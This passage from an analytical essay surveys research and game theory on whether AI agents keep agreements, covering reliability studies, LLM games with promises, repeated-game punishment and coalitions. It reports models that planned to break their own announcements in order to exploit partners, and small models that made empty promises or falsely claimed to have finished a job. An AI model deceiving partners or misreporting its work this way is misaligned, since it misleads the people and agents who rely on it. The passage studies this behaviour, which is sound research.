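Slips come closest to trembles, but they remain common even in recent models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Of the tasks, 165 required web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated an airline's customer service. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in nine runs out of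 ten scores 0.64.

Consistency was low for every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, even as models became more capable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when the experimenters made their tools fail at random, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be a costly breach if the agents had an agreement.

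Some slips come from unclear wording in the task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the inconsistency of agents that operate a computer to ambiguous instructions, and suggests letting agents ask for clarification. Two parts buyers that understand "clean records" differently can each do what they think they promised and still not do what the other expected. Raising the stakes wouldn't prevent this, but a more precise agreement might.

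Agents are less reliable on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 test runs in which reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examines repeated attempts at METR's tasks. In one count that Zhao cites, all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another analysis found that the horizon falls by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 if four runs must all succeed.

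In Zhao's starting model, a constant risk of failure per minute would cut that horizon to a quarter, because four attempts would be as risky as one attempt at a task four times as long. The actual drop was smaller, which could mean that the risk rises as an agent works through a task, or that some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could tell these explanations apart.

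An agent with an average failure rate of 5% may complete many tasks nearly every time and fail a few nearly every time. A second attempt or a second copy of the agent doesn't help much with those few. If the agent could recognise them in advance, it could decline to promise them. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than before. On the web and file tasks, however, the models had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

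These tests measure how reliably agents do the kind of work an agreement might require when the agents have no reason to avoid it, and none of the tests includes a promise.

### Announcements that the agents did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on promises they could profitably break. It used six games in which three to five agents all move at once.

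| Game | Each agent chooses | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | The agents split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | To go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | To volunteer or not | Volunteering pays 0; not volunteering pays 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 otherwise |
| Tragedy of the Commons | To catch 0 to 5 fish | Agents keep their catch, but get nothing if the total exceeds three fish per agent |
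| Public Goods | To contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and the agents share it equally |
| Weakest Link | An effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice the agent's own |

The experimenters told a model which moves it and the others had announced, instructed it to maximise its payoff, and asked for its actual move. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, averaged over models, games and group sizes. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, 68.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the average and GPT-5 was at 63.9%.

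These rates are less alarming than they look, because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements themselves and tested every combination. An agent that ignored its announcement would make the same move whichever one it was assigned, so it would break half its announcements in the two-move games and five-sixths in the six-move games, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7% at every group size. The overall average of 56.6% suggests that the announcements influenced the models, but only weakly.

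Many of the announcements were also not equilibria. In Public Goods, contributing nothing is strictly dominant, so an agent would gain by breaking five of the six possible announcements. GPT-5 broke 83% of its announcements in this game, the same share that a model that never contributes would break.

In Weakest Link, an agent that believes the others does best to match the lowest effort they have announced. If it has announced 5 and a partner has announced 2, any effort above 2 is wasted. GPT-5 broke 83% of its announcements here too, but each breach raised its own payoff without lowering the group's minimum effort. Across all the games, models broke their announcements in 72.9% of cases where they could gain by doing so without harming the group, but in only 38.4% of cases where they could gain at the group's expense.

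Some breaches hurt both the agent and the group. In the Tragedy of the Commons, for instance, models sometimes caught more than they had announced and pushed the total catch over the limit. Shi and colleagues attribute some of these breaches to errors in reasoning about the limit, so these are closer to slips than to planned deviations. They scored only the most common of five answers to each question, so their results leave out many one-off slips.

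They then had GPT-5.1 rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 breaches. For most models, the reasoning in most cases showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. In such a breach, the agent made the move it had chosen, so the breach is neither an execution error nor a deliberate betrayal. Self-enforcement can still work on such agents, because a move that follows the payoffs should change when the payoffs do.

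### Announcements that the agents wrote themselves

Shi and colleagues expected models that break assigned announcements to break their own as well. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same six games but let groups of five agents write their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their moves in turn, heard all the announcements, and chose privately. Afterwards they saw what everybody had done. When all five agents ran on the same model, the shares of broken announcements were as follows.

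| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

No model was honest or dishonest throughout. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke their announcements least often in Weakest Link, where an agreement on full effort is a strict equilibrium, like "both keep" in game B. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements there and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.62, although no agent gains by abandoning full effort while the others keep to it. An agent that makes full effort gets 5 if everybody else does too and −10 if anybody makes none, so full effort beats doing nothing only if the agent is more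 than two-thirds sure of its partners. By the later rounds GPT-5.2 was breaking only about one announcement in ten, but its payoffs hadn't improved, so its agents were presumably keeping promises of very little effort.

The Diner's Dilemma also shows that the breach rate is a poor measure of cooperation. Each of the five agents gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, while an agent that alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.80. Ordering the expensive dish is strictly dominant, as breaking is in game A. GPT-5.2's agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones, and got 2 each. Llama's agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but their average payoff stayed at 2 because they were now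 announcing the expensive dish that they meant to order.

The private plans help separate planned deviations from changes of mind. In the conditions with the most breaches, over 90% of the agents that broke an announcement had already written a plan to make a different move. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share was only 4.5%. An agent in that game can sincerely announce that it will volunteer, hear another agent offer too, and decide to leave the job to it. Such a breach is deliberate, though unplanned. Its frequency also rose with experience, from 10% in the first round to about a third from the fourth round onwards, whereas trembles would not depend on what an agent had learned about its partners.

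Shi and colleagues caution that a plan is also text the model generates, so it may not reflect what drives the move. They also instructed the agent to state separately what it would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

### Partners that read announcements differently

Equilibrium theory assumes that players correctly predict one another's strategies, but agents running on different models may not. Shi and colleagues had five agents play the Diner's Dilemma, with one running on a different model from the other four. The table gives average payoffs when that agent announced first.

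| Odd agent | Other four | Odd agent's payoff | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama's agents behaved as if announcements were commitments. When the others announced cheap dishes, Llama tended to order one too, while GPT and Claude ordered expensive dishes regardless of the announcements. Llama therefore paid for part of its partners' meals. The gap between Llama and the others appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. When Llama announced last, after hearing all the others, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents, because it had more misleading announcements to rely on.

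The pattern doesn't hold for every mixture. Two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than their partners. In Weakest Link, the problem was too little trust rather than too much. One GPT agent among four Claude agents cut everybody's payoff from 5 to about 3.8 if it announced first, and to about 4.8 if it announced last. Two models that are each predictable among their own copies can still form a poor coalition, so Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination before deployment.

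The exact rates are specific to the models tested. Newer, stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, may behave differently. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, more capable models were not more likely to keep their promises, and one of the smallest models, Qwen3-30B, broke the fewest announcements.

### Promises that nobody could have kept

In Wyse and colleagues' board game, a player may promise a chip and later run out of chips. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises that are already impossible to keep when an agent makes them, which they call empty commitments. For example, a chatbot may offer to remind its user tomorrow, though it usually won't run again until the user writes. An agent may be unable to keep its promise because it lacks the necessary tool, won't be running when the time comes, or relies on a third party it can't instruct.

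In one test, five models received 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder or a call from a colleague. Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their runtime, the software that determines when and how they run. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done the job in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could arrange it.

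The gap is large, but both figures have caveats. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Compared with human annotators, the automatic checker sometimes counted a harmless reply as a failure. Even if it was wrong in every such disagreement, the small models' failure rate would be at least 31.5%. Just over half of the requests came from templates, and the small models failed 26.2% of the time on requests adapted from voice-assistant commands.

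With a scheduler available, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. They sometimes promised a reminder but never called the scheduler. They made no tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models.

- Telling the models what their runtime could do cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.
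- Instructing them to use the right tool or decline cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools. With a scheduler, it also made them refuse 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have served.
- Checking each reply and having the model rewrite any that failed cut failures by 42.5 percentage points without tools, and with a scheduler it added less than one point of refusals.

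The tremble model can't represent an empty commitment, because it covers only moves that are available to the agent. A penalty for breach would help only if the agent knew its own limits well enough to stop promising. A partner can do more by checking the agent's set-up in advance, because the set-up already determines whether the agent can keep the promise. For example, the parts buyers could ask one another on Monday for proof that Friday's transfer is in a scheduler. Tang and colleagues studied promises to users rather than to other agents, but a partner that relies on such a promise faces the same problem.

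### Wavering about which coalition to join

Agents can also be inconsistent about whether they want to be in a coalition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tests this with six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. Each episode has a question that requires some mix of mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In every round, the agents compare their coalition with the alternatives, and one agent that prefers an alternative moves to it. The episode ends when no agent wants to move, which makes the grouping Nash-stable, or after 30 rounds.

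The agents reached a stable grouping in 41.8% of episodes when they only stated a preference, and in 58.4% when they reasoned step by step first. The rate rose to 73.2% with a prompt that had them work through each member's skills, the group's likely performance and the cost of coordination. With that prompt, four agents reached a stable grouping 82.3% of the time, and ten agents 57.2%. Groupings were stable more often when agents answered more consistently. When asked the same question again, they gave the same answer 64% of the time with the simplest prompt and 86% with the most detailed one.

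The errors resembled those in quantal response equilibrium. GPT-4 agents chose almost at random when two coalitions differed in value by less than about 0.15, and Llama 3 agents did so when the difference was less than about 0.22. On this scale, an agent working alone is worth between 0.51 and 0.57.

But the stable groupings did not maximise the agents' payoffs. In the study's formula, a coalition's value is the average of its best scores in the three skills minus a coordination cost of 0.15k^1.3 for k members, who share the result equally. Any pair gives its members less than 0.2 each, and larger groups give even less. Agents that maximised this payoff would all have worked alone, yet the final coalitions had 2.1 members on average. A grouping counted as stable once agents stopped asking to move. A "deviation" was only a stated wish to change groups, and members had no promises to keep after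 joining.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model that face the same choice tend to make the same move. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, all five answers from a model agreed in 92.7% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.4% for GPT-5 and 22.2% for Qwen3-30B. Planned deviations by copies are therefore far from independent for some models.

*When Agents Lie* reports that 98% of Llama agents broke their announcements in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, and every member of all 20 groups got −5. Nearly all of them must have announced that they would volunteer, but none did. In El Farol Bar, the Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed home. They averaged 0.01, although two of the five could have earned 10 each. A coalition whose members need to take different roles is likely to fail if they all reason the same way about who should do the work.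 Similarity helped Claude's agents in Weakest Link, where everyone needs to do the same thing.

Agents' errors of judgement are also correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the correlation between agents' errors on the same forecasting questions was 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. If n forecasters have pairwise correlation ρ, they are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies of one model are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

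Models from different companies can make more similar errors than human forecasters do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and warns that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity.

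The effect of a shared developer is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same developer make more similar errors on multiple-choice tests, as do more accurate models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds no effect of the provider in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Both studies find more correlation among more capable models, which suggests that stronger models may make fewer errors but be more likely to make them at the same time.

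Failures can also spread from one agent to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that accept another agent's wrong output as valid and build on it. If they run on the same model, they are also less likely to notice the error. Agents can then fail together even if they would never have made errors at the same time on their own. How often this happens in practice is uncertain, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

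Even the lower of the two correlations from the prediction markets would weaken a guarantee that depends on counting faults. In the earlier example of Eliaz's theorem, nine players with independent failures exceeded the limit of three faults about 0.06% of the time. If their failures instead had a correlation of 0.40 because all nine sometimes succeed or fail together, they would exceed the limit about 2% of the time, more than thirty times as often. With the correlation of 0.68 for copies of one model, they would exceed it about 3.4% of the time. Replacing nine copies with nine different models would thus remove less than half of the risk.

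## Repeated dealings in place of an enforcer

In a single round of game A, an agent that breaks the agreement gains 1 and its partner has no chance to respond. If the two expect to deal with each other again, the partner can respond then, and the breaker may lose more than it gained.

Suppose the agents play game A every week. They agree to keep the agreement until somebody breaks it, and from then on both will always break. An agent values a payoff next week at δ times the same payoff today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If both always keep the agreement, each gets

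2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that breaks the agreement gets 3 once and 0 in every later week. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is credible, at least against an agent acting alone, because "both break" is an equilibrium of each week's game. Agents must be more patient if the gain from breaking the agreement is larger. For example, if a lone breaker got 5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.6.

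The discount factor also accounts for the chance that the dealings stop. If an agent doesn't mind waiting for its payoffs but sees a 10% chance after each round that the dealings will end, its discount factor is 0.9 and it can expect ten rounds in all.

### What the folk theorem allows

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It covers any average payoffs that the players could obtain by some pattern of moves and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. If the game has no fixed end and the players discount the future little enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs.

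In game A that lowest level is 0, so two patient agents can sustain an average of 2 each. They can also sustain a lopsided agreement in which agent 2 always keeps and agent 1 may break in slightly fewer than one round in three. Agent 1 then averages about 2.3 and agent 2 barely more than 0. "Both break" in every round also remains an equilibrium. The theorem shows which agreements could hold, but not which one the agents will reach.

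James Friedman had already shown that any payoffs better for everyone than a one-round equilibrium can be sustained in subgame perfect equilibrium, if the players return to that one-round equilibrium after a breach. Fudenberg and Maskin extended this to harsher punishments. After a breach, two players each limit the other's payoff as much as they can for a set number of rounds, then go back to the agreement. If either fails to do its part, the punishment starts again. This makes some threats credible that would be empty in a single round, so repetition can enforce extortion as well as cooperation. In the version of game A where agent 2 can also sabotage, sabotage gives agent 1 −10 and agent 2 −1. If both are patient enough, an equilibrium exists in which agent 1 always keeps the agreement while agent 2 breaks it every other round. Agent 1 then averages −1, although it would get 0 if both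 always broke the agreement.

For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another. The group can then reward players who accept lower payoffs to punish another player.

If the agents know which round of game A is the last, the agreement fails. Nobody has a reason to keep it in that round, so nobody can be punished then for breaking it in the round before, and so on back to the start. There are two ways round this. First, Fudenberg and Maskin cite work showing that cooperation can survive a known last round if the one-round game has several equilibria. Suppose two agents play game A once and then game B, the joint bid, once. They agree to write the bid together only if both kept the agreement in game A, and otherwise to take small jobs. An agent that breaks the agreement in game A then gains 1 now and loses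 2 later, so the agreement holds for any δ of at least 1/2.

The other way relies on doubt about the partner. If there is a small chance that a player will punish breaches whether or not it benefits from doing so, others may keep a long agreement for most of its duration. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, however small the probability of irrationality, varying the kind that players suspect can again produce nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows.

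### Punishment when agents make mistakes

Permanent punishment costs nothing if nobody ever breaks the agreement. Agents that slip will trigger it sooner or later.

Suppose an agent that intends to keep the agreement breaks it by mistake with probability ε in each round, independently of its partner. (*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a 2026 paper, models errors similarly, with a fixed chance in each round that an agent does the opposite of what its strategy prescribes.) Both agents see every breach but can't tell whether it was deliberate. An agent that intends to break the agreement always does so. Each agent gets 0 in a punishment round. In this example, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.9.

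In a normal round, both keep the agreement with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, and each agent is the only one to slip with probability 0.0475. An agent's average payoff is therefore

0.9025 × 2 + 0.0475 × 3 − 0.0475 × 4 = 1.7575.

Under permanent punishment, the agreement continues to the next round only if neither agent slips, which has probability 0.95² = 0.9025. Its value V to each agent satisfies V = 1.7575 + 0.9 × 0.9025 × V, so V ≈ 9.4. Without errors, V would be 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The agreement lasts 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10 rounds, on average. With five members who slip independently, an agreement that ends at the first breach survives each round with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 and lasts about 4 rounds on average. If the five were copies of one model that always slipped together, it would last an average of 20 rounds.

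Most of this loss comes from the punishment. If the agents ignored every slip, the agreement would be worth 1.7575/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 17.6, but then deliberate breaches would go unpunished too.

Now let both agents break for one round after a breach and then return to the agreement. With probability 0.0975 somebody slips, and the agreement resumes two rounds later instead of one:

V = 1.7575 + 0.9 × 0.9025 × V + 0.9² × 0.0975 × V.

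This gives V ≈ 16.16. An agent that breaks the agreement on purpose gets 3 if its partner doesn't slip, or 2.85 on average, and returns to the agreement after the punishment. Breaking it is worth 2.85 + 0.81 × 16.16 ≈ 15.9, slightly less than keeping it.

The same steps with ε = 0.1 give a normal round an average payoff of 1.53.

| Error rate | Punishment | Value of keeping | Value of one deliberate breach | Deters a breach? |
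|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Permanent | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| 5% | Permanent | 9.4 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 5% | One round | 16.2 | 15.9 | Yes |
| 10% | One round | 13.1 | 13.3 | No |
| 10% | Two rounds | 11.5 | 11.1 | Yes |

One round of punishment stops deterring violations at an error rate of about 7.3%. Errors weaken the threat because an agent that keeps the agreement may be punished anyway when someone slips. They also make keeping the agreement less attractive in the current round, since a partner's slip lowers an agent's payoff by 6 if it has kept the agreement and by only 3 if it has broken it. Less reliable agents therefore need longer punishments, which they will also trigger more often.

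### Generosity, contrition and compensation

Tit for tat, the best-known strategy for such games, keeps the agreement in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It does badly when agents make errors. If two agents use it in game A and one breaks the agreement by mistake, they then take turns breaking it, and each averages −0.5 a round until another error changes the pattern. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, the four outcomes of game A become equally common in the long run, and each agent averages only 0.25 a round, however rare the errors are.

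*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three strategies for handling errors in repeated play. Generous tit for tat leaves some breaches unpunished. Contrite tit for tat doesn't retaliate when it is punished for its own error. Pavlov switches its move whenever its last payoff was low. The generous version worked well against partners that had not adapted to errors, and the contrite version worked well against partners that had. Pavlov was not robust.

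In the one-round scheme with 5% errors, the agents could forgive about 18% of breaches at random, which would raise the agreement's value from 16.2 to 16.4. If they forgave any more, an agent would gain by breaching deliberately.

Early language models responded differently to occasional defection. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes games of 100 rounds in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated partners that defected occasionally, while Llama 3 exploited any partner that didn't always cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, another 2026 paper, language models played four social dilemmas with a discount factor of 0.99, and cooperated less when they could see more of the previous rounds, from none up to 80. In theory, memory should help, because an agent can't punish a breach it has forgotten, but an agent with a longer memory also remembers more of its partner's mistakes.

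Compensation can do better than either forgiveness or punishment, because a payment moves value from one agent to the other without destroying it. Suppose that after every breach in game A the breaker pays its partner 1.15, and that the agents return to "both break" for ever only if the breaker refuses. With 5% errors, this payment just cancels the gain from a deliberate breach. The breaker still has reason to pay, because the rest of the agreement is worth almost 16. The agents then obtain the full 17.6, as if they had ignored every slip. Payments can also fail by mistake, so an agent whose transfer fails needs a second chance to make it.

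*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether four current models make and accept such amends. Two agents on the same model read the outcome of a round of the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each took 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector took none and its partner took 10. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words. In the second of two experiments, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. Each agent then saw what the other had done and made one further move. For each model, the first agent was the lone defector in 30 trials.

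| Model | Defector compensated its partner | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini always returned to cooperation after a compensated apology. When Gemini's defector apologised without compensating, it then cooperated in all 22 trials, but its partner defected in 18 of them. This is consistent with the idea that payment makes an apology credible, but the agents chose when to pay, so the comparison can't establish that payment caused the difference. Claude's results count against that idea, since both agents cooperated in 9 of its 16 trials without compensation. Mistral's defectors cooperated after paying in 18 of 30 trials, but their partners cooperated in only one.

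Some of the failures look more like confusion than bad faith. Several of Claude's messages proposed that both agents choose option A and called this cooperation, although option A was defection.

The experimenters had set the earlier round, so no agent had defected or suffered a loss. The compensation changed the points the agents saw but had no effect on later payoffs, and the trial ended after one more move. The study therefore measures how a model reacts to a breach it reads about. It doesn't test whether amends can sustain an agreement over many rounds, or between agents running on different models.

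### Breaches that nobody sees clearly

In the cases so far, both agents saw every breach, but the parts buyers may have only indirect evidence. If a supplier that looked reliable in the pooled records starts delivering faulty parts, a partner may have contributed bad records, or the supplier's quality may have dropped temporarily.

Suppose the agents never make execution errors, but rely on a check that wrongly reports a breach in 5% of the rounds in which both kept the agreement. With δ = 0.9, one round of punishment deters deliberate breaches only if the check catches at least 63% of them. With permanent punishment, the check needs to catch only 13%, but false alarms reduce the agreement's value from 20 to 13.8. With one-round punishment, they reduce it to 19.1.

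Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel in which each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls both when a member cheats and when demand is weak. The firms treat a price below an agreed level as a breach and compete fully for a number of periods before they return to the cartel. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that low prices come from weak demand. They still fight price wars, because firms would cheat if low prices went unpunished.

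Such punishments hurt everybody, so each one wastes value. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) found a condition under which patient players can avoid nearly all of this waste. Roughly, for any two players, a deviation by one must produce a different pattern of evidence than a deviation by the other. The group can then make the likely culprit worse off and the others better off, as compensation does in game A. The condition fails if the three buyers put unsigned records into one database, because bad entries could have come from any of them. If each buyer signs its file, the evidence may be just as noisy, but it points to a particular buyer.

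### Groups that call off the punishment

Permanent punishment also loses its deterrent effect if the agents can talk to each other. After a breach in game A, both are supposed to break the agreement forever and get nothing, though both would be better off if they resumed cooperating. They will therefore want to call off the punishment, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to fear it.

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu 2019, latest version April 2026) defines a perfect coalitional equilibrium as a plan that no group can profitably depart from after any history, given how the plan will respond. Group members can agree on a joint move now but can't commit to later ones. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of 1/3 as game A, permanent punishment fails this test however patient the players are. So does any plan that always treats the players alike, because symmetric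 punishment gives everyone the same interest in escaping it.

The remedy is to punish one agent at a time. If agent 1 breaks the agreement, it must keep the agreement in the next round while agent 2 breaks it, as a contrite agent would. Agent 1 gets −4 in that round and agent 2 gets 3. If skipping this punishment only postpones it, agent 2 won't agree to skip it, because it would get 2 now and have to wait for its 3. Agent 1 accepts the punishment if the agreement that follows is worth at least 4 to it, which requires δ ≥ 2/3. A punishment that the agents won't jointly cancel therefore requires more patience than permanent punishment, which requires only δ ≥ 1/3.

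With larger groups, Ali and Liu assign each possible group of deviators a scapegoat, whom the others punish as if it had acted alone. A group moves only if all its members agree, so deterring one member is enough to stop it. This can make coalitions stable even when none is stable in a single round. In the earlier game, any two of three agents can share 3, and the excluded agent can always win over one of the partners. Ali and Liu analyse an equivalent problem about roommates. Suppose agents 1 and 2 pair up every round, which gives agent 2 a payoff of 1 each time. If agent 2 leaves for agent 3, it gets 2 once, but from the next round agents 1 and 3 pair up and agent 2 gets nothing. Agent 2 therefore stays if δ ≥ 1/2, and similar threats keep the replacement pairs together. For patient players, the result is the same if deviations must themselves be coalition-proof.

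Punishing a scapegoat doesn't work against members whose interests coincide completely, because the others can't punish one of them without punishing them all. This applies to copies of an agent that serve the same owner, but not to copies that serve different owners, whose payoffs differ however alike the copies are.

Secret payments can also hold together a side deal that breaks a wider agreement. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm buys goods worth 10 in each round from two suppliers, either of which could meet its whole demand at no cost. In a single round, competition leaves the suppliers with nothing. With δ = 2/3, repeated dealings can give the firm 4 and each supplier 3 per round. If the firm makes a separate deal with one supplier and keeps at least 4, all three return to the competitive outcome for good. That supplier then gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, an average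 of 2 a round, so it refuses. If the firm keeps less than 4, the others ignore the deal and the firm has lost money. This deterrent works only if the other supplier can see who paid whom. If the payment is secret, the firm can hand over all 10 in the first round and collect 10 in every later one. The supplier then averages 3.3 and the firm 6.7, so both gain and the original agreement fails. Agents with private channels and accounts could make the same kind of deal.

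An existing coalition may also want something from agents outside it. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, a preliminary draft, study a fixed group of insiders that runs an agreement without an enforcer and may renegotiate it over time. Outsiders take no part in the renegotiation, so the insiders will drop any reward or punishment promised to them the next time they renegotiate. If the insiders renegotiate every round, they can motivate outsiders only by paying them in the same round, after the work. The insiders pay because each would otherwise lose part of its future share. If buyers 1 and 2 want buyer 3's records, they should therefore offer money on delivery rather than a favour next month.

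In Miller and Watson's model of countries that cut pollution, outsiders cut more than insiders and get lower payoffs. In the earlier model of climate treaties, members made most of the cuts and outsiders did better. The results differ because insiders in Miller and Watson's model can pay outsiders to cut more.

### Agents without a lasting identity

All of these schemes assume that an agent that breaks an agreement will still be around later to face the consequences. But an owner can copy an agent, shut it down or rename it, which is why Wyse and colleagues doubted that agents would acquire lasting reputations.

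Renaming is the simplest case. Suppose agents never make execution errors, δ is 0.9, and everybody trusts strangers. An agent can then break the agreement, take a new name and start again with a new partner. It gets 3 in every round instead of 2, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. To deter this, taking a new name has to reduce the agent's payoff by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Distrust of strangers would be enough, because an agent with a new name loses 2 if partners break the agreement in their first round with any unknown agent. But every honest newcomer loses this too, and both agents in a new pair would gain by cooperating from the start.

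Repeated dealings can enforce an agreement when somebody who controls the agent's choices has future deals to lose. An agent's payoff is mostly its owner's, so an owner that trades under one name for years can lose future deals even if it uses a new agent for each of them. If nobody can trace the agent to its owner, the relevant discount factor is the agent's own, and an agent due to be shut down on Friday has a known last round.

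Suppose ten copies of an agent trade under one name, each with a different partner, and all ten partners respond to a breach by any copy. The owner then risks ten relationships, but it can also break ten agreements at once and gain 10 instead of 1, so cooperation still requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. Slips, however, become much more damaging. At an error rate of 5% per copy, all ten copies avoid a slip in only 60% of rounds. Under permanent punishment, all ten agreements would end after about two and a half rounds on average, even if the partners never slipped.

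An owner may also keep an agent's name but replace the model behind it. The owner still has as much to lose, but the name's record no longer indicates how often the agent slips. If the slip rate has risen from 5% to 10%, a single round of punishment no longer deters breaches in game A.

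## Conditional programs, mediators and contracts

When agents have no future dealings to lose, three other devices can make an agreement hold. The agents can let their programs read each other before acting, delegate their moves to a mediator, or sign a contract that requires a payment if someone breaks the agreement.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs a move. Suppose both agents in game A submit a program that keeps the agreement if the other program is identical and breaks it otherwise. Both then keep the agreement, and each gets 2. An agent that submits anything else faces a partner that breaks the agreement, so it gets at most 0. Neither agent gains by switching programs, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.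 Breaking is dominant in the original game because the partner's move doesn't depend on an agent's own choice, but here the partner's move depends on which program the agent submits. The same program appears in work from as early as 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

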